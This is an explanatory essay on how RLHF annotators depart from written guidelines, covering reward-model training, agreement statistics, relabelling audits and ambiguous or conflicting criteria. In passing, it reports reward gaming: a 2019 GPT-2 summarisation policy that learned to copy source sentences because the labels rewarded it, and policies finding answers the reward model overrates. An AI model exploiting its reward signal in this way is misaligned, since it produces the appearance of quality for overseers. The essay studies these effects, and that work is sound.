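# How preference annotators depart from written guidelines, and what reward models learn from it

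## How guidelines become preference labels and reward scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. A company writes a guideline that tells paid annotators how to judge. The annotators read two or more answers to the same prompt and record which is better. This record is called a preference label. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these labels by giving any answer a score. Then they train the language model, called the policy in this role, to write answers that score highly.

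Companies use the method mostly where no program can check an answer. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his RLHF course, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem can be called correct or incorrect, but readers can still choose between them. He adds that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

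The reward model is trained on prompts, answers and labels, not on the text of the guidelines, so any instruction that annotators misread, skipped or overrode is missing from its training data. The remaining questions are how far the labels depart from the guidelines and how much of that departure carries over into the reward scores.

### What guidelines contain

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, one of the first general-purpose language models that a company trained this way. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gave them three criteria. A helpful answer follows the user's intention. It uses clear language, addresses the question the user meant to ask, and does not ramble. A truthful answer is accurate and does not mislead. For instance, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer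 should refute the premise rather than call the matter unclear. A harmless answer does not harm people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, the environment or institutions.

These criteria conflict, so OpenAI told annotators which to prioritise. They were to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In those evaluations, they were still to favour the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not high-stakes, as medical or legal advice would be. For borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and beyond that to use their best judgment.

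OpenAI released the instructions for the final evaluations, but annotators produced the training labels under instructions with the opposite priority. Someone who audited the training labels against the released instructions would count many as mistakes even though the annotators had followed the instructions they were given. OpenAI also amended the instructions during the project when they proved confusing or inconsistent, so the right label for a given pair could depend on when it was labeled.

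A more recent guideline comes from NVIDIA. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released more than 40,000 human comparisons together with the instructions behind them, which few others do. Annotators rate each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the guideline sets the order in which those qualities should decide the preference:

1. Overall helpfulness, which is itself a summary of the other four.
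2. Correctness and completeness, with instruction-following and factual accuracy as the deciding aspects.
3. Coherence and clarity, including formatting that makes the answer easier to read.
4. Length, which in most cases should have no direct effect.
5. Complexity of language, which should likewise have none unless everything else is tied.

This is far more specific than the InstructGPT text, but it still leaves some points unclear. A one-point gap in helpfulness can justify either "slightly better" or "better", because the two ranges overlap. One passage has annotators slightly prefer the shorter of two tied answers, while another only allows a preference based on length, without specifying whether shorter or longer is better.

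According to Lambert, the instructions that the largest companies give their annotators are normally never seen outside the lab. Some companies do publish a behaviour specification, which describes how the finished model should act. The best-known is OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists its components: hard rules that no user or developer can override, defaults that they can override, considerations to weigh in grey areas, and short examples that usually pair a compliant answer with a violation. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model complies if it starts on the plan and violates the spec if it first demands an ethical justification.

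In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. A model should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a basis for judgment when instructions don't settle what to do. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so fail to teach what to do in hard cases. The same weakness would hurt an annotator guideline, because annotators need help with hard cases.

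A behaviour specification describes how a model should behave, whereas an annotator guideline is a procedure for judging answers. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match its Model Spec, partly because training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with it. Outsiders cannot trace where the mismatch arises. Lambert describes the path from specification to data to behaviour as largely unaudited.

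### One comparison from start to finish

The guideline of Wang and colleagues includes a worked example in which the prompt asks who won Euro 2024, the men's European football championship. Response 1 names Spain but puts the final in Munich on July 13th. Response 2 names England and puts it in Berlin on July 14th. Spain beat England in Berlin on July 14th, so Response 1 has two errors and Response 2 has one, but Response 2's error is the winner, which is what the prompt asked for. Under the guideline, annotators should weigh the overall impact of mistakes, not their number, so they should prefer Response 1.

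An annotator reads both answers and may search the web but may not use language-model tools. After rating each answer separately, the annotator picks one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. The annotator can also use a seventh option to mark both answers as invalid. The annotator must justify the choice in writing, in 10 to 50 words.

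Three to five annotators label each comparison independently. Wang and colleagues keep the three labels closest together and discard the comparison if those three differ by more than two points. Otherwise, they round the average of the three to a whole number. They include comparisons that round to zero in the published dataset but don't train the reward model on them.

The written guideline was probably not the only influence on these choices. One vendor, Scale AI, supplied annotators for the general, science and coding questions, and their labels cluster at "better" for one answer or the other. Another vendor, Translated, supplied the multilingual annotators, whose labels cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger verdicts, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier and the answers closer in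 quality.

### From labels to scores

The reward model turns such choices into numbers by means of a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A for the given prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged 0.

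For each labelled pair, training computes the loss −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is large when the model gave the winning answer a low probability of winning. Reducing the loss means raising the winner's score and lowering the loser's. The size of this adjustment is proportional to one minus the probability the model had assigned to the winner, so a label that contradicts a 0.95 prediction moves the scores nineteen times as much as one that confirms it. If annotators split three to one over the same pair, the loss is lowest when the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.75, which corresponds to a score lead of about 1.1 points. Training therefore moves the scores toward reproducing how often annotators chose each answer. The formula doesn't include the guideline, so a mistaken label moves the scores as much as a correct one would.

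In the football example, training on a correct label raises the score of the Spain answer relative to the England answer, but the label doesn't include the reason for the preference. It is consistent with both "the right winner matters more than the right date" and "answers that mention Munich are better", and only thousands of other comparisons can distinguish the two.

The way preferences are collected affects how many labels one mistake changes. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers at a time because this yields many pairs quickly, with 6 pairs from four answers and 36 from nine. The pairs are not independent, so an annotator who mistakenly ranks the worst of nine answers first reverses eight pairs. Treating the pairs as separate data points also caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass, fitting its training pairs at the expense of new ones. The team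 solved this by processing all pairs from one prompt together. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the labels to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the strength of each preference. Wang and colleagues instead scaled the loss so that a strong preference counts for more than a slight one.

In the last stage, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this with about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. Because a policy can find answers that the reward model scores higher than they deserve, they subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts from the model they started with.

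The choice of reward model makes a large difference to the model trained with it. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model separately with several reward models. The starting model scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user prompts. Training with the reward model built from the general, science and coding labels raised the score to 87.0, while training with the one built from the multilingual labels raised it to only 69.8. The training prompts also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone.

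### Reference labels and three kinds of departure

An annotator's label is judged against a reference label, which is the label that a careful reading of the guideline supports. Usually the people who wrote the guideline or outside experts set the reference label. For example, in *ReportLogic* (2026), a benchmark of the logical quality of long research reports, three annotators compare two reports on each criterion. An expert adjudicator then resolves the disputed points, records which criteria were decisive, and makes sure that the final label fits the written guidelines. A departure is any label that differs from the reference label. Departures have different causes, and what can be done about a departure depends on its cause.

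Random error has no consistent direction. It happens when, for example, an annotator misreads the question, confuses Response 1 with Response 2, or is tired. Extra annotators greatly reduce its effect. If each of three people errs independently on 10% of comparisons, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%.

A systematic departure recurs in the same direction. Suppose annotators regularly choose the longer of two tied answers, although the NVIDIA guideline favours the shorter. Using three such annotators instead of one would not correct the error, because they make the same choice for the same reason, and a larger dataset would only contain more of the same error.

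The remaining kind is a judgment on a point the guideline leaves open. The NVIDIA guideline explicitly allows a subjective preference about complexity of language when two answers are otherwise tied. Prompts can also be ambiguous. In a university lecture, *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, Zhao (2026) gives the example "Tell me about Python", which one annotator may take to be about the programming language and another about the snake. Ouyang and colleagues recognised a version of this in their own project, where annotators had to infer what the user wanted from prompts they had not written themselves. If the guideline's authors have entered a reference label for such a case, a differing label counts as a departure, but it would be odd to call it an error, because the written guideline does not settle which label is right.

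A single label is not enough to tell which kind it is. An annotator who chose the England answer may have clicked the wrong button or may habitually count errors. Distinguishing the two requires repeated labels or the written justification.

### What agreement measures, and what it misses

Reference labels are expensive, so most projects report how well annotators agree with one another. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people give the same label; for InstructGPT's training annotators it was about 73%. Its weakness is that people who guess also agree some of the time. Chance-corrected agreement removes that part. The usual version for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

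κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score is zero when annotators agree only as often as they would by guessing, and one when they agree perfectly. Suppose two annotators go through 100 pairs of answers twice, first choosing the better answer in each pair, then deciding whether the first answer contains an unwarranted refusal, which is rare.

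| Question | Same label | Split | Agreement rate | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better? | 40 "first", 40 "second" | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Is there an unwarranted refusal? | 10 "yes", 70 "no" | 20 | 80% | 68% | 0.38 |

In the first row, each annotator says "first" half the time, so two annotators guessing at that rate would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, of items. In the second row, each says "no" 80% of the time, so two guessing at that rate would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The actual agreement rate is the same in both rows, but much less of it reflects shared judgment in the second.

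Weighted kappa measures agreement on graded labels. It penalises two annotators who each call a different response "much better" far more than two who each call a different response "slightly better". Wang and colleagues report a very high weighted kappa of 0.89, but they say they calculated it after removing outlying labels and comparisons with large disagreements. It therefore overstates how much the annotators agreed in their original labels.

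None of these measures involves the guideline. Suppose four annotators label the football example. Three depart from the guideline by counting errors, and they choose the England answer as slightly better because it has one error and the Spain answer has two. The fourth follows the guideline and chooses the Spain answer. The filtering rule that Wang and colleagues used drops the fourth label as an outlier, so the England answer enters the training data as the winner with 100% agreement. Zhao therefore advises projects to look for shared biases that high agreement might mask.

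The remedy is to measure agreement with the reference labels separately from agreement between raters. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, reports one set of kappas between two lay raters and another between the raters' average and the authors' scores. The two sets were close, which nobody could have known from the first alone.

### Where people still label in 2026

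Human annotators no longer do all of this work. In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward a policy for a correct result or a passed test, without preference labels. For other tasks, an LLM grader, a language model prompted with criteria, can judge answers in place of a person. In some methods, people write the principles and a model applies them.

Human annotators remain most useful where answers cannot be checked and judging them takes expertise. Wang and colleagues required annotators to have relevant degrees for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. They also noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, even though these companies had the strongest models available to do the work. The hiring is decent evidence that the companies valued the data, but it does not show how much of it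 went into reward models.

Annotators now also write rubrics, which list the criteria and the points or levels that someone else, often an LLM grader, uses to score answers. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), a benchmark of factual completeness, required annotators to score 90% on a quiz about the guidelines and attend two 45-minute trainings before writing any rubrics, and audited a tenth of the finished jobs. These checks make sense because a mistake in a rubric affects every answer scored with it, while misreading a guideline when comparing two answers spoils only one label.

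## How often annotators agree with the guideline's authors

In a few projects, the researchers who wrote the guideline labeled the same items as their annotators. The annotators' agreement with the researchers ranged from little better than chance to about as high as the researchers' agreement with one another.

### Four-way choices at OpenAI in 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks: continuing fiction in a happy style, continuing fiction in a vividly descriptive style, summarising Reddit posts, and summarising news articles. Annotators from the vendor Scale AI saw four candidate texts at a time and picked the best. Afterwards, two researchers labelled each item in a sample of 100 that annotators had already answered, drawn from the happy continuations and the Reddit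 summaries.

The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with annotators on 38% of the continuations and 46% of the summaries. Guessing among four options would produce 25%, so the chance-corrected figures are:

- researchers with each other: (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47
- researchers with annotators, continuations: (0.38 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.17
- researchers with annotators, summaries: (0.46 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.28

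These rates come from the paper's main text, but its appendix gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between pairs of annotators, and puts agreement between researchers and annotators at 44% for continuations and 38% for summaries, each with a standard error of five points. The mistake is probably in the main text, since the appendix sets out all the comparisons side by side. The two versions differ on which task had lower agreement between researchers and annotators, but in both, annotators agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with each other.

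The researchers' own 0.47 is also low, given that they wrote the instructions. Ziegler and colleagues attribute this partly to the candidates, which came from the same model and were often similar, and partly to the task. Each summary tended to have some flaw, so picking the best meant deciding whether, say, a missing point was worse than a clumsy sentence. The instructions were too short to help with that. For Reddit posts, they described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one as including information that was not in the post. Annotators also had about 100 example comparisons labelled by the researchers.

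Scale AI's quality control may have widened the gap. The company taught the task to a small group of trusted annotators, then tested its freelancers on items where several of the trusted group agreed. This kept the freelancers' labels close to the trusted group's, but agreement with the researchers was checked only occasionally, using a small number of the researchers' labels.

### The policy that learned to copy

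As a result, the policy trained on 60,000 human labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, although the researchers had not built in any mechanism for copying. Annotators preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. But they preferred the output of a trivial program that copies the source's first three sentences to the policy's summaries 55% of the time on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

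The first of two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They say they told annotators to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't tell them to penalise copying. The untrained model sometimes copied, and its summaries were accurate when it did, so the labels reinforced copying. This fits the researchers' own check of 30 summaries per dataset, which found 26 and 29 accurate summaries from the copying policy, against 8 and 19 from a model that had learned from human-written summaries and paraphrased badly.

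That doesn't explain why annotators preferred copied sentences to summaries by human writers. The researchers suspect that annotators mostly checked whether a summary was copied, because this was very easy and let them work quickly. Labels were arriving continuously while the model trained, which made quality control harder, and the team failed to catch the behaviour in time.

If annotators were simply rewarding accuracy, they followed the written guideline, and the guideline left out something the researchers cared about. But if they were checking for copying instead of reading, their labels depart systematically from the guideline. The study has no record of how annotators made their choices, so it can't show which explanation is right, and both could be true of different annotators. The instructions in the appendix make this harder to judge because they mention neither redundancy nor copying,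 so annotators must have learned about redundancy from the examples or from Scale AI. The instructions for news articles also count a summary as bad if it contains quotations that are not verbatim, which if anything favours copying.

### Closer supervision in 2020

A year later, an overlapping OpenAI team returned to the Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The paper cites the earlier mismatch between what researchers wanted and what annotators rewarded, and describes what the team changed. They collected labels in large batches between rounds of model training. During paid training, new annotators immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen, and why, for some comparisons. The team kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers, and later dismissed the weakest performers. It also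 kept in touch with annotators through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls about disagreements.

Annotators chose between two summaries, so guessing would give 50% agreement. On the subset of comparisons that the researchers had labelled most heavily, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.54 and 0.46, respectively. These figures exclude comparisons on which either person was indifferent. Across the whole training set, estimated agreement between annotators and researchers was 73%, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

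The researchers' agreement with each other had barely changed since 2019, from 0.47 to 0.46, while the annotators' agreement with the researchers had at least roughly doubled. The comparison is rough because the formats and models differ. The change in how the team trained, selected and supervised annotators is a more likely cause than an easier task, which should have raised the researchers' agreement with each other too.

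The researchers on this project agreed with each other about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons. They knew the instructions equally well with or without the discussion, so the instructions alone can't explain why they agreed more often after it.

The instructions leave some judgments to discussion. They list six qualities of a good summary (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style), and annotators are meant to give more weight to those near the top. But there are no hard and fast rules for trading one quality against another, which annotators are expected to learn "through practice and feedback". Suppose one summary captures the point of a post but gets a detail wrong, and another is accurate but misses the point. Essence ranks above accuracy, which favours the first summary unless the error is serious enough. Two researchers can settle how serious it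 must be by talking it through, and can then apply the answer to similar cases.

Some of the 95% probably has more ordinary causes. One researcher may have pointed out an error that the other had overlooked, or one may have given way. The study doesn't separate these causes. But the annotators' training worked similarly, by showing them the researchers' verdicts and reasons. The 77% therefore measures how well the researchers passed on their judgment by every means available, including the selection of annotators. Someone who had only the written guidelines would probably have scored lower.

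### From agreement to accuracy

An agreement rate is not an accuracy rate, but under strong assumptions one gives the other. Suppose every comparison has one right answer under a shared standard, each person finds it with probability p, and their errors are independent. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For the researchers in 2020, a was 0.73. The square root of 0.46 is about 0.68, so p is about 0.84, which means each researcher would depart from the shared standard on roughly one comparison in six. Allowing for one standard error in the agreement rate, p lies between about 0.81 and 0.87.

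For two people with different accuracies, p₁ and p₂, the relation becomes 2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). With 77% agreement between annotators and researchers, this gives the annotators an accuracy of about 90%, higher than that of the researchers whose standard they were learning. The annotators may really have been more accurate, since they had far more practice, but the gap between 77% and 73% is within sampling error, so it is weak evidence that they were.

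The independence assumption is partly testable, because it predicts how much majority voting should improve agreement with the researchers. Annotators in the training set agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies that each was right about 83% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 92% of the time, which should raise agreement with the researchers from 72% to about 78%. Stiennon and colleagues observed a rise from 72% to 77%. This is decent evidence that these annotators, after their training, mostly made independent mistakes.

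The test can't detect a mistake that the researchers also make, and such mistakes can make the estimate much too high. If two researchers both wrongly choose the longer summary on the same 10% of comparisons and agree on 73% overall, they must agree on 70% of the rest, where the formula gives an accuracy of 82%. Their accuracy over all comparisons is then 0.9 × 0.82, or about 73%, not the 84% estimated from the same agreement rate. The equation also has a second solution at p = 0.16, because two people who are right 16% of the time agree as often as two who are right 84% of the time.

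Shared errors of this kind do occur. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* compared crowdworkers with trained experts in 2025.

The study found that crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 components of empathy. When annotators compare two answers, such generosity can change the label only if they overrate one answer more than the other.

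The estimate can also err in the other direction. Where the guideline leaves a point open, no one has a standard to match, but the formula still counts a difference of taste as an error.

### Larger datasets, looser supervision

The agreement rates published for InstructGPT measure how often annotators agreed with each other, not with the researchers. The annotators who produced the training labels had passed a screening test. Part of the test compared their rankings of answers with the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. These annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired without the test, agreed with each other 77% of the time.

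Anthropic supervised its annotators' choices much less. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a dataset for which crowdworkers largely used their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The company hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make the data as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. It selected crowdworkers for how well they wrote in conversation with the model, rather than for their agreement with other people's judgments.

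When Anthropic's researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, or 0.26 after correcting for chance. They called this agreement poor, but suspected that the sample was unusually bad because their reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. The reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if some of the crowdworkers' errors were random and averaged out.

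The crowdworkers did have one clear instruction, to reward only answers that were honest as well as helpful. They still often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, which are among the easiest falsehoods to check. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking, but this is a systematic departure from a written rule, and the 63% figure does not show it.

Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for safety training, crowdworkers agreed with each other 82% of the time on whether a single answer was safe, but only 62% of the time on which of two answers was more helpful and 61% on which was more harmless. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 69% of comparisons for helpfulness and 67% for safety when they judged the two separately, but on 62% when they gave a single overall verdict. Researchers inspected a tenth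 of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but fewer than 80% of the combined ones.

The approval rates look too high. If errors are independent, annotators who agree with each other 69% of the time are right about 81% of the time, not 90%. One likely reason for the gap is that inspectors who can see the label accept some verdicts they would not have given themselves. Approval rates are therefore not directly comparable with results from blind relabelling.

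### Later audits by relabelling

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) later had three experienced members of their laboratory relabel 160 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, with the added options "both are good" and "both are bad". By majority vote, the answer the crowdworker had rejected was better in 25% of cases, and both answers were bad in another 25%. When the three picked a winner, they therefore reversed the original label at least a third of the time, which is close to the 37% disagreement that Anthropic's researchers found. However, the relabellers also used their own sense of "better", and their chance-corrected agreement with each other was only 0.46, so some of the reversals are differences of opinion.

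The results are much better for code. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), a platform on which people compare programs written by language models, two experienced programmers relabelled the votes from 470 sessions without seeing the originals. They ran the programs and had up to ten minutes for each decision. They agreed with the original votes 80% and 86% of the time, and with each other 83% of the time. Under the independence assumption, these rates imply an accuracy of about 91% for the voters and 87% and 94% for the two experts, so the voters were about as reliable as the experts. Code is presumably easier to judge because a program either does what the user asked or visibly fails. Most disagreements were over pairs of programs that both ran but handled inputs or error messages differently.

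In *SciArena* (2025), researchers vote on answers to questions about the scientific literature. Three of the paper's authors reviewed a sample of these votes and gave verdicts on 133, which is a less strict check than voting blind themselves. They judged 74% clearly reasonable, 17% acceptable although another vote would also have been defensible, and 9% incorrect. If they had voted blind, they would probably have disagreed with some of the acceptable votes too, so the disagreement rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 9% to 26%.

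*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) makes the most direct recent comparison between a project's authors and its annotators, using older data. In MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the authors and the experts they recruited had labelled some of the same answers. Jha kept the 246 items on which each group was internally unanimous. The two groups gave different verdicts on 30.5% of them, usually because one group called a tie, and named opposite winners on 8.5%. In another dataset, MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 9.2% of 2,885 such items. Unanimous items are easier, so the rate of disagreement between groups is probably higher across all items. Two experts labelling the same MultiPref comparison gave different labels half the time.

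Both groups' labels still put the six models in each dataset in the same order. Reversals in opposite directions largely cancel out when averaged over thousands of comparisons. Jha estimates that with ten models instead of six, switching annotator groups would have changed the order with a probability of 0.86. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels, which a reward model trains on, are right.

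The table collects the rates for which guessing has a clear value.

| Task | Who is compared | Agreement rate | Guessing | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations and Reddit summaries, 2019 | Two researchers | about 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Continuations and Reddit summaries, 2019 | Researcher and annotator | 38% to 46% | 25% | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
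| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Researcher and annotator | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Anthropic conversations, 2022 | Researcher and annotator | about 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
| Code, 2025 | Expert and original voter | 80% and 86% | 50% | 0.61 and 0.72 |

The three audits from 2025 and 2026 show how much informed people differ over which answer is better. This is related to agreement with a guideline, but none of the audits tests labels against a detailed guideline that a company wrote for training a commercial model.

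### When the better answer is still bad

An annotator can correctly choose the less harmful of two answers even when that answer falls short of what the company wants. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) examined about 4,200 answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had preferred as the less harmful of two. It assessed whether each answer was acceptable on its own, meaning that the model declined a harmful request or explained what was wrong with it, and did not dispute the crowdworkers' choices.

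Only 11.8% of the winning answers passed. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, such as by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and won because the alternative was worse. The auditors sorted the answers themselves, so the exact shares depend on their judgment, but they would have to be badly wrong for most of the winners to be acceptable.

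Annotators can also prefer answers that are factually wrong. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) reports that more than 40% of the preferred answers were incorrect in a check of 50 question-and-answer examples from Anthropic's dataset. The sample was small and filtered, and some of the incorrect answers may well have been less wrong than the rejected ones.

Even if researchers and annotators agreed on every one of these comparisons, the preferred answers could all be unsafe or false. The labels record only which answer was better, so a reward model trained on them can learn to rank one harmful answer above another without learning that both are unacceptable. To record that both are unacceptable, annotators need a way to reject both, such as the "both are bad" option that Yeh and colleagues added.

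## What annotators do when guidelines are vague, silent or in conflict

An agreement rate treats every comparison as having one right label, but a guideline doesn't always supply one. It may not mention the relevant difference between two answers, it may use a word that people interpret differently, or two of its criteria may favour different answers. Annotators still have to choose, and some of their disagreement in these cases is not error.

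### A hotline for the wrong country

When OpenAI had annotators rank answers to users who brought up self-harm, some favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of annotators falling back on their personal biases when instructions are underspecified.

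These labels are hard to call mistakes. A US hotline is useful to a user in the US, and a prompt often doesn't reveal where the user lives. To mark the answer down, annotators would have had to think about the company's users in other countries, and apparently nobody had asked them to. But if most of the annotators live in the US, their labels will still be skewed in the same direction, as they would be if annotators systematically departed from the guidelines. Something similar may have happened in 2019, when annotators rewarded copying in summaries and OpenAI's written instructions didn't mention it.

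Mu and colleagues also illustrate how specific instructions must be for different annotators to reach the same verdict. Their simplified example covers requests that the model should refuse outright. An answer with a short apology and a statement that the model can't help scores 7, each undesirable quality, such as judgmental language, costs a point, and an answer with disallowed content scores 1. Rules like these cover only the problems their writers foresaw. If the writers later find a gap, the old labels still reflect whatever annotators did without the rule, and fixing them often means relabelling or collecting new data.

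### One word, several readings

Most guidelines mention helpfulness, but annotators can read the word in different ways. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. Suppose a user writes that they have just lost their job and asks what to do. One answer explains the law on redundancy pay, another sympathises, and another lists five things to do this week. Each annotator picks a different answer and can defend it by citing the same word in the guideline.

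Testing annotators for consistency would not reveal the problem. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same label when shown the same pair a month later, and will look very reliable. High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out the problem either, since they may share a reading the company didn't intend.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that what a company should do next depends on why annotators disagree. It may make sense to train models that adapt to different users if annotators value different things, but the company should fix the question if annotators are interpreting it differently. The three readings of "helpful" are only an illustration, and they do not measure how common each one is.

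Some evidence from language models suggests that a long, detailed text can still leave this much room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three LLM graders OpenAI's full Model Spec, a prompt and an answer, and asked them whether the answer complied with the spec, violated it or was ambiguous. Any two graders agreed about 70% of the time, and chance-corrected agreement among all three was 0.42. The researchers read the graders' reasoning and found that much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the spec's principles and wording.

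These were 2025 models, and OpenAI has since reorganised the spec. The researchers also wrote the prompts to force difficult trade-offs, so agreement on everyday prompts would presumably be higher. But unlike annotators working from memory, all three graders were given the full spec with every answer, so forgetting it can't explain their disagreement.

### When two criteria conflict

Criteria can each be clear and still favour different answers. If someone with a headache asks for advice, "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, but "See a doctor" is safer and fits better with a rule about referring people to experts.

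In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such conflicts arise in Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and in PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of human safety labels. They took 21 principles from an earlier project, including "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". For each principle, they asked GPT-4o which of two answers fitted it better, and allowed it to choose neither. In 15% to 20% of pairs, GPT-4o chose different answers for at least two principles. In the rest, it either chose the same answer every time it made a choice, or chose neither answer for all 21 principles.

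They then checked which principle the human label matched in each conflict. In Anthropic's data, annotators sided most often with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They sided least often with being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. This is roughly as expected, since this part of the data was about avoiding harm rather than being helpful. But annotators didn't always side with the same principle when it conflicted with others, perhaps because they weighed each case on its merits or had different priorities from one another, or because GPT-4o misjudged some of the pairs.

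More strikingly, when at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other, human labels went against the principles in 28.9% of pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, which seems to me too strong a description of the annotators' behaviour.

The annotators were not working from these 21 principles, and the principles can count as agreed when only one favours an answer and the other twenty are neutral. The 28.9% figure also depends on GPT-4o's judgment. When Buyl and colleagues asked two other models which answer was better overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against GPT-4o's reading of the principles in 9.3% of these pairs in Anthropic's data, and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. Pairs where those models declined to choose were not counted, so the rates would probably be higher if they had been forced to choose. Some of the 28.9%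 is therefore probably annotators disagreeing with GPT-4o rather than being careless.

Even when principles agree, they can all fail to account for the same problem. In one of Buyl and colleagues' illustrations, being helpful, avoiding harm and referring to experts all favour the answer "911" over "You should call the emergency telephone number". But 911 is not the emergency number in most countries, so the hotline problem arises here too.

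Buyl and colleagues note that adding principles covers more cases but creates more conflicts, while narrowing them does the opposite. A guideline can also rank its criteria, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Annotators then know which criterion should usually take priority, but they still have to decide when an answer is so much more helpful that an exception applies.

The finished label doesn't show how the annotator settled the conflict. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that a dataset can therefore appear to follow a list of principles even when annotators or tie-breaking rules made many of the decisions. Razeghi recommends recording the reasons, as judges do in written opinions. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) similarly criticizes annotation in general because annotators normally keep no record of which guideline they applied to which item. The short justifications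 that NVIDIA required for HelpSteer3-Preference are a partial exception.

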